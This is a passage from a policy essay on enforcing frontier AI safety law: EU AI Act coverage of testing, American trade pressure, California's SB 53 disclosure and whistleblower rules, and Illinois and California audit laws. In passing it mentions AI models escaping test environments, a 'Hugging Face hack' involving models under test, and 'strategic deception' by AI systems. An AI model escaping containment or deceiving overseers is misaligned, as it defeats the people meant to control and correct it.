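Commission officials have given different accounts of when the rules apply. In September, the Commission told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. In October, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that officials could enforce the law from the testing phase if a loss of control affected the EU's internal market. Punto Informatico reports that another official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected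 the EU market.

The difference matters for near misses, such as when an agent breaks out of its test environment but stays inside the developer's network. The AI Office could act in such a case if the duties cover a model's whole life, but on the narrower reading it would have to wait for damage outside the network.

Some of the people who know the law best doubt that it covers AI models before release. Benifei and three other members of the Parliament argue that current rules do not apply during research, testing or development. They are campaigning for new liability rules, however, which gives them a reason to emphasise gaps. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, written around the moment a company puts something on the market. In his view, using the AI Office's powers on unreleased models raises difficult questions of interpretation.

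The Commission may have found a way around the exemption for testing before release. Bloomberg's sources say it could allege that the incidents involved a failure to assess risk during internal research, rather than that the test itself was a breach. The Commission could also make a simpler argument. OpenAI said that the models behind the Hugging Face hack included one it had never released, which suggests that another was already public. If that model was on sale in Europe at the time, the exemption would not obviously cover it.

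Officials have a reason to avoid a court ruling on the question. As long as the law is unclear, a cautious developer may treat its tests as if the Act covered them. If the Commission lost a case, every developer would know that the Act didn't cover such tests. But if the Commission never brings a case, developers may reach the same conclusion.

### American pressure

Donald Trump has repeatedly accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. The table lists the main American threats and sanctions alongside the Commission's actions in the same months.

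| When | United States | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| August–September 2025 | Trump threatens tariffs and chip export restrictions over digital rules | Fines Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business |
| December 2025 | The State Department denies visas to a former EU commissioner and four campaigners | Fines Musk's social network X €120 million |
| January 2026 | No new measure over these cases | Opens an investigation into X over sexual images made with its chatbot, Grok |
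| July 2026 | Trump says the EU will pay "a very big price" | Fines Google €890 million |
| August–October 2026 | Trump continues to oppose AI regulation | Sends its first requests under the AI Act |

The first threats didn't stop enforcement. The Grok investigation began within weeks of the visa bans, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), and the AI Office used its new powers about a month after Trump's July warning. In September, Google also changed how it displays search results, so companies were still taking European rules seriously.

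American pressure could have made enforcement slower or milder without stopping it. According to press reports in September 2025, the EU's trade commissioner held up the Google fine for several days during trade talks. The Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, and Google's parent company had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025, so the €890 million fine of 2026 was less than 3% of the maximum. But the Commission rarely imposes fines close to the maximum, so the low percentage is only weak evidence that it feared American pressure.

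The threats are large compared with the fines for breaching the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. EU countries exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. If exports stayed the same, an extra tariff of one percentage point would cost

€530 billion × 0.01 = €5.3 billion a year.

The largest possible fine on OpenAI for breaching those duties would be about $1.2 billion on revenue of $40 billion. The fine and the tariff sum aren't directly comparable, because American importers and customers would pay part of the tariff and a fine is meant to change a company's behaviour. Still, carmakers and winemakers would notice the tariff immediately, and their governments would complain to the Commission.

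In terms of the model, retaliation gives the EU another cost of enforcing its law. If r is the expected cost of retaliation, the EU does better by enforcing only when

b > m + r.

The AI Act applies beyond Europe, so a company can't escape it by moving, which keeps m low. But this broad reach also raises r, because most of the companies the Act covers are American.

The best direct evidence of such fear comes from an EU official who told AFP anonymously in October that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on American technology. But this was one official's prediction, and two months later the Commission was reportedly preparing to investigate two American companies.

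The AI Office has few staff, its powers are new and the law on testing is unclear, which is enough to explain its caution without trade pressure. Differences in how the Commission treats companies would be stronger evidence of such pressure. If it investigated a Chinese developer promptly but waited a year over a similar breach by an American one, fear of retaliation would be a likely explanation, and even more likely if it regularly delayed decisions against American companies until after trade talks. There have been too few cases so far to check for either pattern.

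The Commission could also persuade other governments to act, so that the EU would be at less of a disadvantage. The EU supports a Finnish and Norwegian plan for an international AI safety monitoring body, which 20 more countries have signed. After the Democrats won the American midterms, the EU renewed its push for a global agreement, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Such an agreement would help the EU much less if it left out the United States, where most frontier developers are.

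### The United Kingdom and South Korea

The United Kingdom has no law on frontier models. The Labour government announced in July 2024 that it would put binding requirements on the developers of the most powerful ones, but it has not introduced a bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill partly because they feared making the country less attractive to AI companies. The government says existing regulators should oversee most AI where people use it. This is sensible for a hiring tool, but it does little about a model that escapes during testing, before anyone uses it.

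South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year, to give companies time to adapt. The act includes safety duties for models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. Its maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. With annual revenue of $40 billion, OpenAI takes in that much every 16 seconds. The grace period therefore makes almost no difference to a frontier developer's incentives, although it may matter to a Korean start-up.

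Both countries have much smaller markets than the EU, so developers would lose less by staying away. The model predicts that such countries will be more lenient, and these two are, but they also have other reasons to be. South Korea has domestic developers to protect. Britain's AI Security Institute tests many models before their release only because developers let it, and a long fight over a bill could end that access.

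## Whether disclosure produces public pressure

A government that hesitates to fine AI developers may still require them to publish their safety plans and report their accidents. Supporters of disclosure laws hope that public exposure will discipline companies even when officials don't.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), the expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047, wrote in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that greater transparency "can advance accountability, competition, and public trust". They also called for "public-facing transparency requirements to best advance accountability" (quoted in Inside Global Tech, *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation*, 2025). The California Legislature repeated the first phrase almost verbatim in SB 53's findings. It added that safety would also depend on developers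 "taking due care", which the law doesn't require.

### How disclosure is supposed to work

*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes an "action cycle" through which disclosure changes behaviour. A company publishes information, and someone reads it, understands it and makes a different choice because of it, such as buying from a competitor. The company notices the lost business and improves. If the information is false, nobody reads it, or the readers have no choice to make, the company has little reason to change.

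Managers subject to a disclosure law have to guess how readers will react and then decide what, if anything, to change, whereas a safety standard tells them what to do and a pollution tax tells them what polluting will cost. Fung and colleagues therefore distinguish policies that have some effect from policies that achieve their purpose. For example, factories that had to report toxic emissions cut them overall, but some may have switched to chemicals they didn't have to report, and others only changed how they estimated their emissions.

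*Full Disclosure* (2009), a book on 18 disclosure policies, finds that disclosure works best when the information fits into something readers already do, which it often doesn't. The book also concludes that the information is often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it is meant for.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Fung and colleagues' favourite example was restaurant hygiene. County inspectors in Los Angeles score each restaurant out of 100, and from 1998 restaurants in most of the county had to display the resulting grade (A, B or C) in the window. Customers see the grade while they are choosing where to eat, and they can go to another restaurant nearby.

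The share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% when the programme began to 83% by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project. The project also cites a 2003 study by the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, who found that revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and fell by 1% at those with a C. They concluded that the grades made restaurants cleaner and estimated that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

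*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that people had cited the 20% figure in 61% of the debates it identified about adopting grades elsewhere. The paper then extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that the figure didn't hold up. One of California's largest salmonella outbreaks had hit the south of the state before the grades began, and illness was already falling. Jin and Leslie's method detected the same apparent effect in other southern counties that hadn't changed their grading.

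In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion but acknowledged that the fall in illness in Los Angeles was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, questioned whether grades in one county could have cut illness by 20% across the whole region.

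Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on hygiene scores or revenue. So customers and restaurants probably did react to the grades, but the evidence that fewer people fell ill is weak. Ho was later a senior adviser on the California report, which recommends outside checks on developers' claims as well as disclosure.

### Slavery statements in Britain

Britain's Modern Slavery Act 2015 resembles SB 53 more closely. Companies with turnover above £36 million must publish an annual statement on what they have done about slavery in their business and supply chains, as the Ethical Trading Initiative's *ETI welcomes Modern Slavery Act 2015 Committee's report* explains. They can largely choose what to include, and can comply by stating that they have done nothing. Supporters expected competition between companies to produce a "race to the top", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource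 Centre's *UK Modern Slavery Act* (2021).

Disclosure under the UK's Modern Slavery Act was poor. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Independent Review of the Modern Slavery Act* quotes the reviewers' estimate that more than a third of eligible companies weren't complying. Businesses and campaigners mostly blamed weak enforcement, the lack of penalties and confusion about what to report. In 2024, a House of Lords committee found companies' statements inconsistent and complained that the law didn't mandate their content, according to techUK's *House of Lords Committee publishes inquiry findings*. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2025) expected the government to standardise the content and strengthen the penalties.

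SB 53 already has fines, and it covers a handful of large companies instead of thousands. But it lets each company decide what to write under each heading, which makes the companies' documents hard to compare.

### Pressure from workers and from inside

Disclosure can also work through people other than customers. In 2009, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began sending local newspapers a press release when an inspection led to a fine of more than $40,000. Chance largely determined which companies near that cut-off got the publicity, so Johnson (*Regulation by Shaming*, 2020) could separate the effect of publicity from other influences.

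After OSHA issued a press release about a workplace's violations, violations at similar workplaces within three miles fell by 73%, according to a study by Johnson described by Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to get the same reduction. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers feared how their own workers would respond. According to an article from the American Economic Association, the effect may be smaller now because unions are weaker and local newspapers are struggling.

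American drinking-water suppliers have had to report their violations to customers every year since 1998. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, estimate that this requirement cut violations of health standards by about 33%. It made little clear difference whether a supplier had to mail the report to every home or only publish it in a newspaper. Customers' politics made no detectable difference either. Hardly any customers could switch suppliers, because nearly all suppliers are local monopolies. Baker and colleagues think suppliers most likely improved because they learned from measuring and reporting their own performance.

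AI developers might likewise learn from writing their own risk assessments, even if nobody else reads them. But water suppliers had to measure particular contaminants against legal limits, and SB 53 sets no such limits.

The table compares the restaurant grades with the two main kinds of document that large developers produce under SB 53.

| | Restaurant grades | Published safety frameworks | Incident reports |
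|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes them | A county inspector | The developer | The developer |
| Who can check them | The inspector, at the next visit | The attorney general, during an investigation | State officials, if the developer cooperates |
| Who reads them | Anyone at the door | Mostly specialists | Officials, while the legislature and governor get an anonymous yearly summary |
| What readers can do | Eat elsewhere | Complain, criticise or change supplier | Alert other officials |

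### Who writes and checks AI safety documents

Besides its framework, a large developer must publish a report on each new model by the model's release date. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A developer that used none need only say so. Because the report isn't due until release, it may also come too late to warn anyone about dangerous tests, and one of the models in the Hugging Face hack had never been released.

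Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could therefore demand the missing passages later, but ordinary readers have to trust that the developer had a good reason. The California report recommended legal protection, or "safe harbors", for outside evaluators, but SB 53 contains none.

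Even an honest developer may not know what happened. Fung and colleagues describe how American states tried to make hospitals disclose medical errors, which at the time killed an estimated 44,000 to 98,000 people a year. The policy failed partly because errors usually happen when few people are present, and even the doctors may not notice them. AI escapes can be just as hard to spot. OpenAI took days to connect the Hugging Face attack to its own tests. According to an article in the National Law Review, the California report documents "strategic deception" by AI systems.

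Official records can be badly incomplete too. Baker and colleagues cite a federal audit that found states had correctly passed on 76% of health-based water violations to the federal government, but only about 16% of failures to monitor or report.

### Who reads them

The documents are technical, and the safety report for a major model can be well over 100 pages long. Most chatbot users will never open one. The likely readers are journalists, competitors, academics and watchdogs such as the Midas Project, which compared OpenAI's framework with the safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex before it complained.

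Some of these readers publish scores. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Few of the frameworks set numerical limits on acceptable risk or specified when the company would pause development.

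*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Alexander Wan and colleagues, covered a broader range of disclosures. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the researchers had changed the criteria and added companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

Both studies grade what companies publish, so a company could score well with a framework it ignores. Stelling's team also works with SaferAI, which campaigns for strict rules, and different criteria would have produced different scores. Neither study can show whether SB 53 has helped, because both came out before it took effect.

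The Future of Life Institute gives AI companies letter grades, which are much easier to understand than a safety framework. But it can't inspect their labs or make them display their grades.

Readers of a disclosure may also care about something other than safety. *From Food to Finance* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2005) observes that many shoppers used nutrition labels, which were meant to reduce heart disease and cancer, to lose weight. Similarly, an investor who learns that a model is unusually good at hacking may decide that the company is worth more.

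### What readers can do

People can protect themselves from a dirty restaurant by not eating there, but cancelling a chatbot subscription does not protect them from a cyberattack or a pandemic that the model helps to cause.

Customers could still punish a developer severely if they wanted to. If a safety report moved just 1% of OpenAI's revenue to its competitors for a year, the company would lose

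$40 billion × 0.01 = $400 million,

or 400 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. But even business customers, who have the most reason to react, would need to believe that a competitor was safer, and a competitor that disclosed less might look safer without being so.

AI researchers may be the closest equivalent to the workers in Johnson's study, since companies struggle to replace them. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, accusing him of not being "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The employees used their power over the company to overrule the people responsible for overseeing Altman. Many held shares whose value depended on the company's survival.

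### Incident reports stay inside government

SB 53's incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, and the public has no right to see them. The office or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security. The office must allow only staff with "a specific need to know" to see the developers' assessments of risk from internal use.

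From January 2027, the office will give legislators and the governor a yearly report that combines the incidents without naming the developers. Customers won't be able to tell which developers had incidents, so the report won't benefit companies with good records or harm those with bad ones.

KQED contrasts this with California's law on data breaches, which makes hacked companies tell the public. Such laws seem to help a little. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti estimated that these laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%.

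There are good reasons to keep some reports secret. A detailed account of an escape could help someone repeat it, and companies may be more candid in private. American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA since 1976, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. NASA removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports so others can learn from them. California could do the same with AI incidents, but with so few large developers, readers could often guess which one was involved.

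In the EU, developers also disclose mainly to officials. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, developers send their safety frameworks and model reports to the AI Office. They must publish summaries only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

Secrecy also weakens the pressure on officials. A regulator who ignores a public warning may have to explain why the next day, but if the warning was confidential, the public may not learn of it until after a disaster, if ever.

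### Published promises as evidence

Voters can react to a safety report only at the next election, when they will also be thinking about the cost of living, but a court can act whenever someone with the right to sue brings a good case. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack relies partly on OpenAI's public assurances about how carefully it tested its models. Those assurances could therefore cost OpenAI money even if hardly any voters read them.

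In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court allowed an activist to sue Nike over its public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike settled for $1.5 million in 2003. It also stopped publishing its corporate responsibility report for a while. In 2004, California voters made it harder for private individuals to bring such cases.

A company can't respond to SB 53 by disclosing nothing, but it can write its safety framework more vaguely. The more seriously courts take these frameworks, the more reason a company's lawyers have to remove anything specific.

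Insurers and large customers can get around this problem because they don't have to rely on published documents. An insurer could refuse to cover a developer until it had seen the redacted passages, and a bank could require the developer by contract to report escapes. These arrangements would mainly protect the insurer or the bank, though, and outsiders might never learn what the developer had disclosed.

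### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal what a company leaves out of its documents. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission did. Most of the employees who gave their names were fired, quit under pressure or lost responsibilities.

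Employees of AI companies have faced similar threats. In 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the threat after the report.

SB 53 bans contracts that stop safety staff from reporting serious dangers or violations of the law, and it forbids retaliation against those who do. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee who made the report every month on the investigation, and normally tell directors about complaints every quarter. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue without waiting for the attorney general, as the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. Once the employee shows that the report contributed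 to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report.

These protections cover only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers an escape by accident has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report violations of the law. That may not help if the escape was dangerous but legal.

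SB 53 also protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists or the public. The Anthropic researcher whose resignation drew a reaction from Congress in September 2026 took his warning to the public. An employee who uses the protected channels can inform officials, but can't create public pressure unless those officials choose to speak publicly.

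SB 53 offers whistleblowers no financial reward. Dyck and his co-authors found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14% in industries without such rewards. A share of SB 53's fines would be a weak incentive, though, because even 30% of the maximum fine would be $300,000, which could be less than a year's pay for an AI researcher.

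### A first step or a cheap substitute

Brookings describes SB 53 as a first stage that prepares for later regulation, and disclosure has worked that way before. Fung and colleagues cite the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, which made banks publish data on their lending. Early data suggested that some banks were discriminating, and Congress then allowed regulators to consider a bank's lending record when deciding whether to approve a merger.

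But disclosure also appeals to politicians who would rather not regulate. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued that lawmakers like disclosure because it looks like action, costs the government little and attracts less opposition than a ban. SB 53 fits this description quite well, since Newsom could claim credit for regulating AI while the companies avoided audits. If people find the published documents reassuring, the law could also give them the "false sense of security" he had feared from SB 1047.

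Disclosure still requires political will. The Obama administration proposed putting workplace safety records online, and the Trump administration delayed the plan indefinitely, according to the Ash Center's *Transparency Policy Project*. The White House similarly stopped the Center for AI Standards and Innovation from publishing its model assessments.

Bank regulators could use the mortgage data because they already had the power to block mergers. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power over AI developers. It must review their incident reports, but SB 53 doesn't let it order a developer to change anything.

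## Proposals that rely less on political will

Legislators can make a safety law less dependent on officials' willingness to enforce it by giving courts, injured people, insurers or auditors a role in enforcement. These designs still depend on politics, because a legislature has to adopt them and can later weaken them, but each makes it harder for one reluctant official to stop enforcement.

### Duties that courts can enforce

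A law can give an agency a deadline and let outsiders sue if the agency misses it. This mainly helps in the period after a law passes, when an authority is supposed to write rules and prepare to apply them. Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, anyone can sue the US Environmental Protection Agency for failing to do something the law requires of it. The agency accepted that lead in the air harmed people's health but wouldn't set a limit for it. An environmental group sued, an appeals court ruled against the agency in 1976, and the agency set a limit in 1978.

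In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that judges can make a federal agency take a specific action that the law requires, but can't supervise how well it pursues a broad goal. If a law required an agency to publish rules for AI auditors by a certain date, a court could therefore order it to publish them, but couldn't require the rules to be good.

Deadlines can also make an agency's work worse. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved just before the Food and Drug Administration's deadlines had more safety problems later. The agency disputed their data.

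Requiring a minimum number of inspections has a similar weakness. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to raise inspections to the required minimum at randomly chosen factories (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). Inspectors visited these factories more than twice as often and cited them for more violations. But the regulator imposed costly penalties no more often, and average pollution didn't fall significantly. When inspectors chose which factories to visit, they already concentrated on the worst polluters, so the extra visits mostly went to factories that polluted less.

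### Private suits

If individuals can sue a company for breaking a safety law, the law can be enforced even when the attorney general ignores it. Biometric privacy laws in Illinois and Texas provide an approximate test of this. Illinois passed a law in 2008 that lets people sue companies that collect their fingerprints or face scans without consent. Texas passed a similar law in 2009, but only its attorney general can enforce it. Illinois residents sued Facebook in 2015 and eventually settled for $650 million. No Texas attorney general used the Texas law until 2022, although that case produced a larger settlement of $1.4 billion from Facebook's parent company.

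Legislators can also weaken such a law later, as they did in Illinois. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court ruled that every scan counted as a separate violation, which exposed some employers to enormous damages. The next year, the legislature limited each person to one payment.

Illinois had tried allowing private suits before, but the Senate-passed version of its frontier AI law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), rules out private suits under it. Companies had good reason to want this, since lawyers choose cases by the likely payment, not by how much risk a company creates.

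Private suits would also fail to cover most near misses, because nobody has been injured. The Clean Water Act of 1972 partly solves this problem for pollution by letting citizens who use a polluted river sue over permit violations and seek penalties that go to the government. Environmental groups can often build a case from the pollution records that factories must file publicly. AI incident reports in California and Illinois are confidential, so a similar right to sue would be much less useful there.

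Citizens can't bring a Clean Water Act case if the government is already pursuing one diligently, which gives polluters an incentive to find a friendly prosecutor. In the 1990s a company called Laidlaw asked South Carolina to sue it before an environmental group could. Laidlaw's lawyer drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee, but a judge still let the group's case go ahead.

### Agencies that don't depend on a yearly budget

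Fees can pay for enforcement even when legislators would rather spend the money elsewhere. From January 2027, a large developer needs a current disclosure statement on file to operate a frontier model in Illinois. The Senate's version of the act makes each developer pay its share of the cost of administering it, including any deficit from earlier years. The state's emergency management agency can impose a $1,000 penalty for each day a statement is missing or false, without waiting for the attorney general. Larger penalties go into a fund connected to the attorney general's office, which gives that office a small financial reason to bring cases.

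The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, had stronger protection than this. When Congress created it in 2010, it funded the bureau through the Federal Reserve instead of a yearly appropriation and allowed the president to dismiss its director only for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court removed the director's protection in 2020 but upheld the funding in 2024. Guaranteed funding is of little use, however, if an agency's head doesn't want to spend it. In February 2025, Donald Trump's acting director told the Federal Reserve that the bureau didn't need its next payment. Congress later cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half.

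Fees can also make an agency dependent on the companies that pay them. The Food and Drug Administration's drug fees expire every five years, and the agency negotiates the terms of each renewal with the industry. Illinois's fees do not need regular renewal, but only a handful of developers will pay them, and each can object to the state agency's estimate of its costs.

### Liability and compulsory insurance

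Under strict liability, a victim has to prove that a company's product caused harm but not that the company was careless. A law can also require the company to buy insurance against such claims. The insurer then has a reason to inspect the company and charge it more if it takes risks, even if no official has opened a case.

*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), by Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White, estimated that leaks from fuel tanks fell by more than 20% when Michigan stopped paying for clean-ups from a state fund and left tank owners to buy private insurance. Insurers could calculate prices from data on thousands of tanks and leaks, but nobody has such data on AI catastrophes.

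The largest AI risks would also exceed what any company could pay. Suppose that a developer is worth $200 billion and that its model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected damage is

0.001 × $2 trillion = $2 billion a year,

but the developer can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is

0.001 × $200 billion = $200 million.

A developer that cared only about money would refuse to spend $300 million a year to remove a $2 billion risk.

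The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes, so that a developer pays for the large risk while it still has the money. If one accident in 100 of a certain kind would cause $2 trillion in damage, the developer would owe an extra $20 billion for each of the others. But judges would have to guess the odds, and the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the victim's actual loss. Weil's plan would therefore probably need new legislation.

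The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators of American nuclear power stations to buy insurance for each site and to contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident. Together, the insurance and the pool provide roughly $16 billion. In return, the act caps the industry's liability, and Congress has repeatedly extended this arrangement. AI developers might ask for the same bargain. An early draft of California's SB 813 offered them something similar by presuming, in injury cases, that a certified developer had taken reasonable care.

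### Rewards for whistleblowers

Paying whistleblowers a share of fines helps authorities learn of breaches, but whistleblowers get nothing if the attorney general never seeks a fine. The federal False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government, avoids this problem by letting whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf. If the Justice Department declines to take over the case, the whistleblower can usually continue alone and keep up to 30% of the money recovered. A developer that lied about its safeguards to win a federal contract might already be open to such a suit.

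The frontier AI laws in California and Illinois contain nothing similar. An administration that wants to stop a whistleblower's case can also have the Justice Department ask a court to dismiss it. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida held that the Constitution doesn't allow private people to bring such cases, although other courts had allowed them for decades.

### What Illinois auditors will check

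Audits make it harder for a company to hide a breach, and they don't require an official to suspect one first. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois duty as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work.

As enacted, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* doesn't require large developers to have a safety framework until 2028, when the yearly audits also begin. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee, which can't depend on the result.

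Auditors can see all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, but the developer can make them read it on its premises and forbid notes or copies. They must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the act's section on safety frameworks, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. They don't have to judge whether the framework is any good or the models are safe. Incident reporting comes under a different section, so an auditor who discovered an unreported incident might not have to mention it. Illinois copied California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word.

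The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit. State officials receive the redacted copy too. They could presumably demand the full report during an investigation, but they would first need a reason to investigate.

OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported SB 315, according to *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) classifies the bill's sponsorship as broadly bipartisan. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill, he complained that many federal politicians were "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation", the Daily Herald reports. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies with most to lose, may have found it easy to accept an audit against frameworks they write themselves. But Anthropic was asking for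 much more by the time of the signing. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing by outsiders and a power to block dangerous models.

### California certifies auditors but doesn't require audits

Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The final text of SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also decide how to suspend bad ones. The law expressly doesn't require any developer to hire an auditor. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under these standards counts as evidence but doesn't settle the case.

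Earlier versions of SB 813 were more ambitious. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reports that legislators first dropped the legal protection for certified developers, then a new state commission to write safety standards. Fathom, an AI policy nonprofit, sponsored the bill, and supporters included the Omidyar Network and the Alliance for Secure AI. The trade group TechNet opposed it because it would add to the patchwork of state rules.

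TechNet and three other business groups had also opposed the companion bill, AB 1405, complaining that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standards. That was a reasonable objection to compulsory audits, but SB 813 was an attempt to create such standards. The committee's analysis lists four earlier California bills, including SB 53, that required audits in one version but not in a later one. Trade groups' response to an audit requirement once qualified auditors exist will show how much the lack of standards mattered to them.

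AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that, nobody can sell an audit of compliance with state AI law without registering, and the state can remove auditors for misconduct. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it. The signed law bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only during the audit.

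The 2025 version of AB 1405 would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year, according to an estimate reported in the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Auditors will pay registration fees, but the agency can spend the money only if the legislature appropriates it. Future legislators could therefore cripple the register without repealing the law. The Business Software Alliance (2025), the software industry's trade group, opposed the bill. BABL AI, which sells AI audits, supported it (Werner, 2025, *BABL AI Supports California's Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill*). A register that keeps out careless auditors would also protect established firms like BABL AI from cheaper competitors.

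### The experiment in Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested what happens when companies stop choosing their own auditors. Gujarat already required factories with a high potential to pollute to hire an outside firm every year to measure their emissions. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did.

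The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. In a randomly chosen half, the researchers changed the auditors' incentives. They assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers remeasured some of the same chimneys and pipes soon after the auditors left. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

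Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the legal limit. The factories also reduced their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters improved. The factories presumably expected the regulator to act once it had accurate figures. Because the researchers introduced most of the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

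| | Gujarat experiment | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an audit compulsory? | Yes | Yes, for large developers | No |
| Who chooses the auditor? | Random assignment | The developer | The company |
| Who pays? | A central pool | The developer | Usually the company |
| Can the fee depend on a favourable result? | No | No | No, for verification organisations |
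| Does anyone repeat the auditor's work? | Yes, for a random sample | No requirement | No requirement |
| Can a public body discipline auditors? | Yes | No specific power | Yes |

Illinois's ban on fees that depend on the result leaves much of the problem in place. Suppose that an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and that a critical report lowers the chance of being hired again from 90% to 50%. The report costs the auditor

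(0.9 − 0.5) × $2 million = $800,000

in expected income for the next year alone. With random assignment and a central pool, it would cost nothing.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack shows how much outside investigators can depend on AI developers. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to access a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. METR still published embarrassing findings, but an organisation that needs this kind of help has to consider whether the developer will offer it again.

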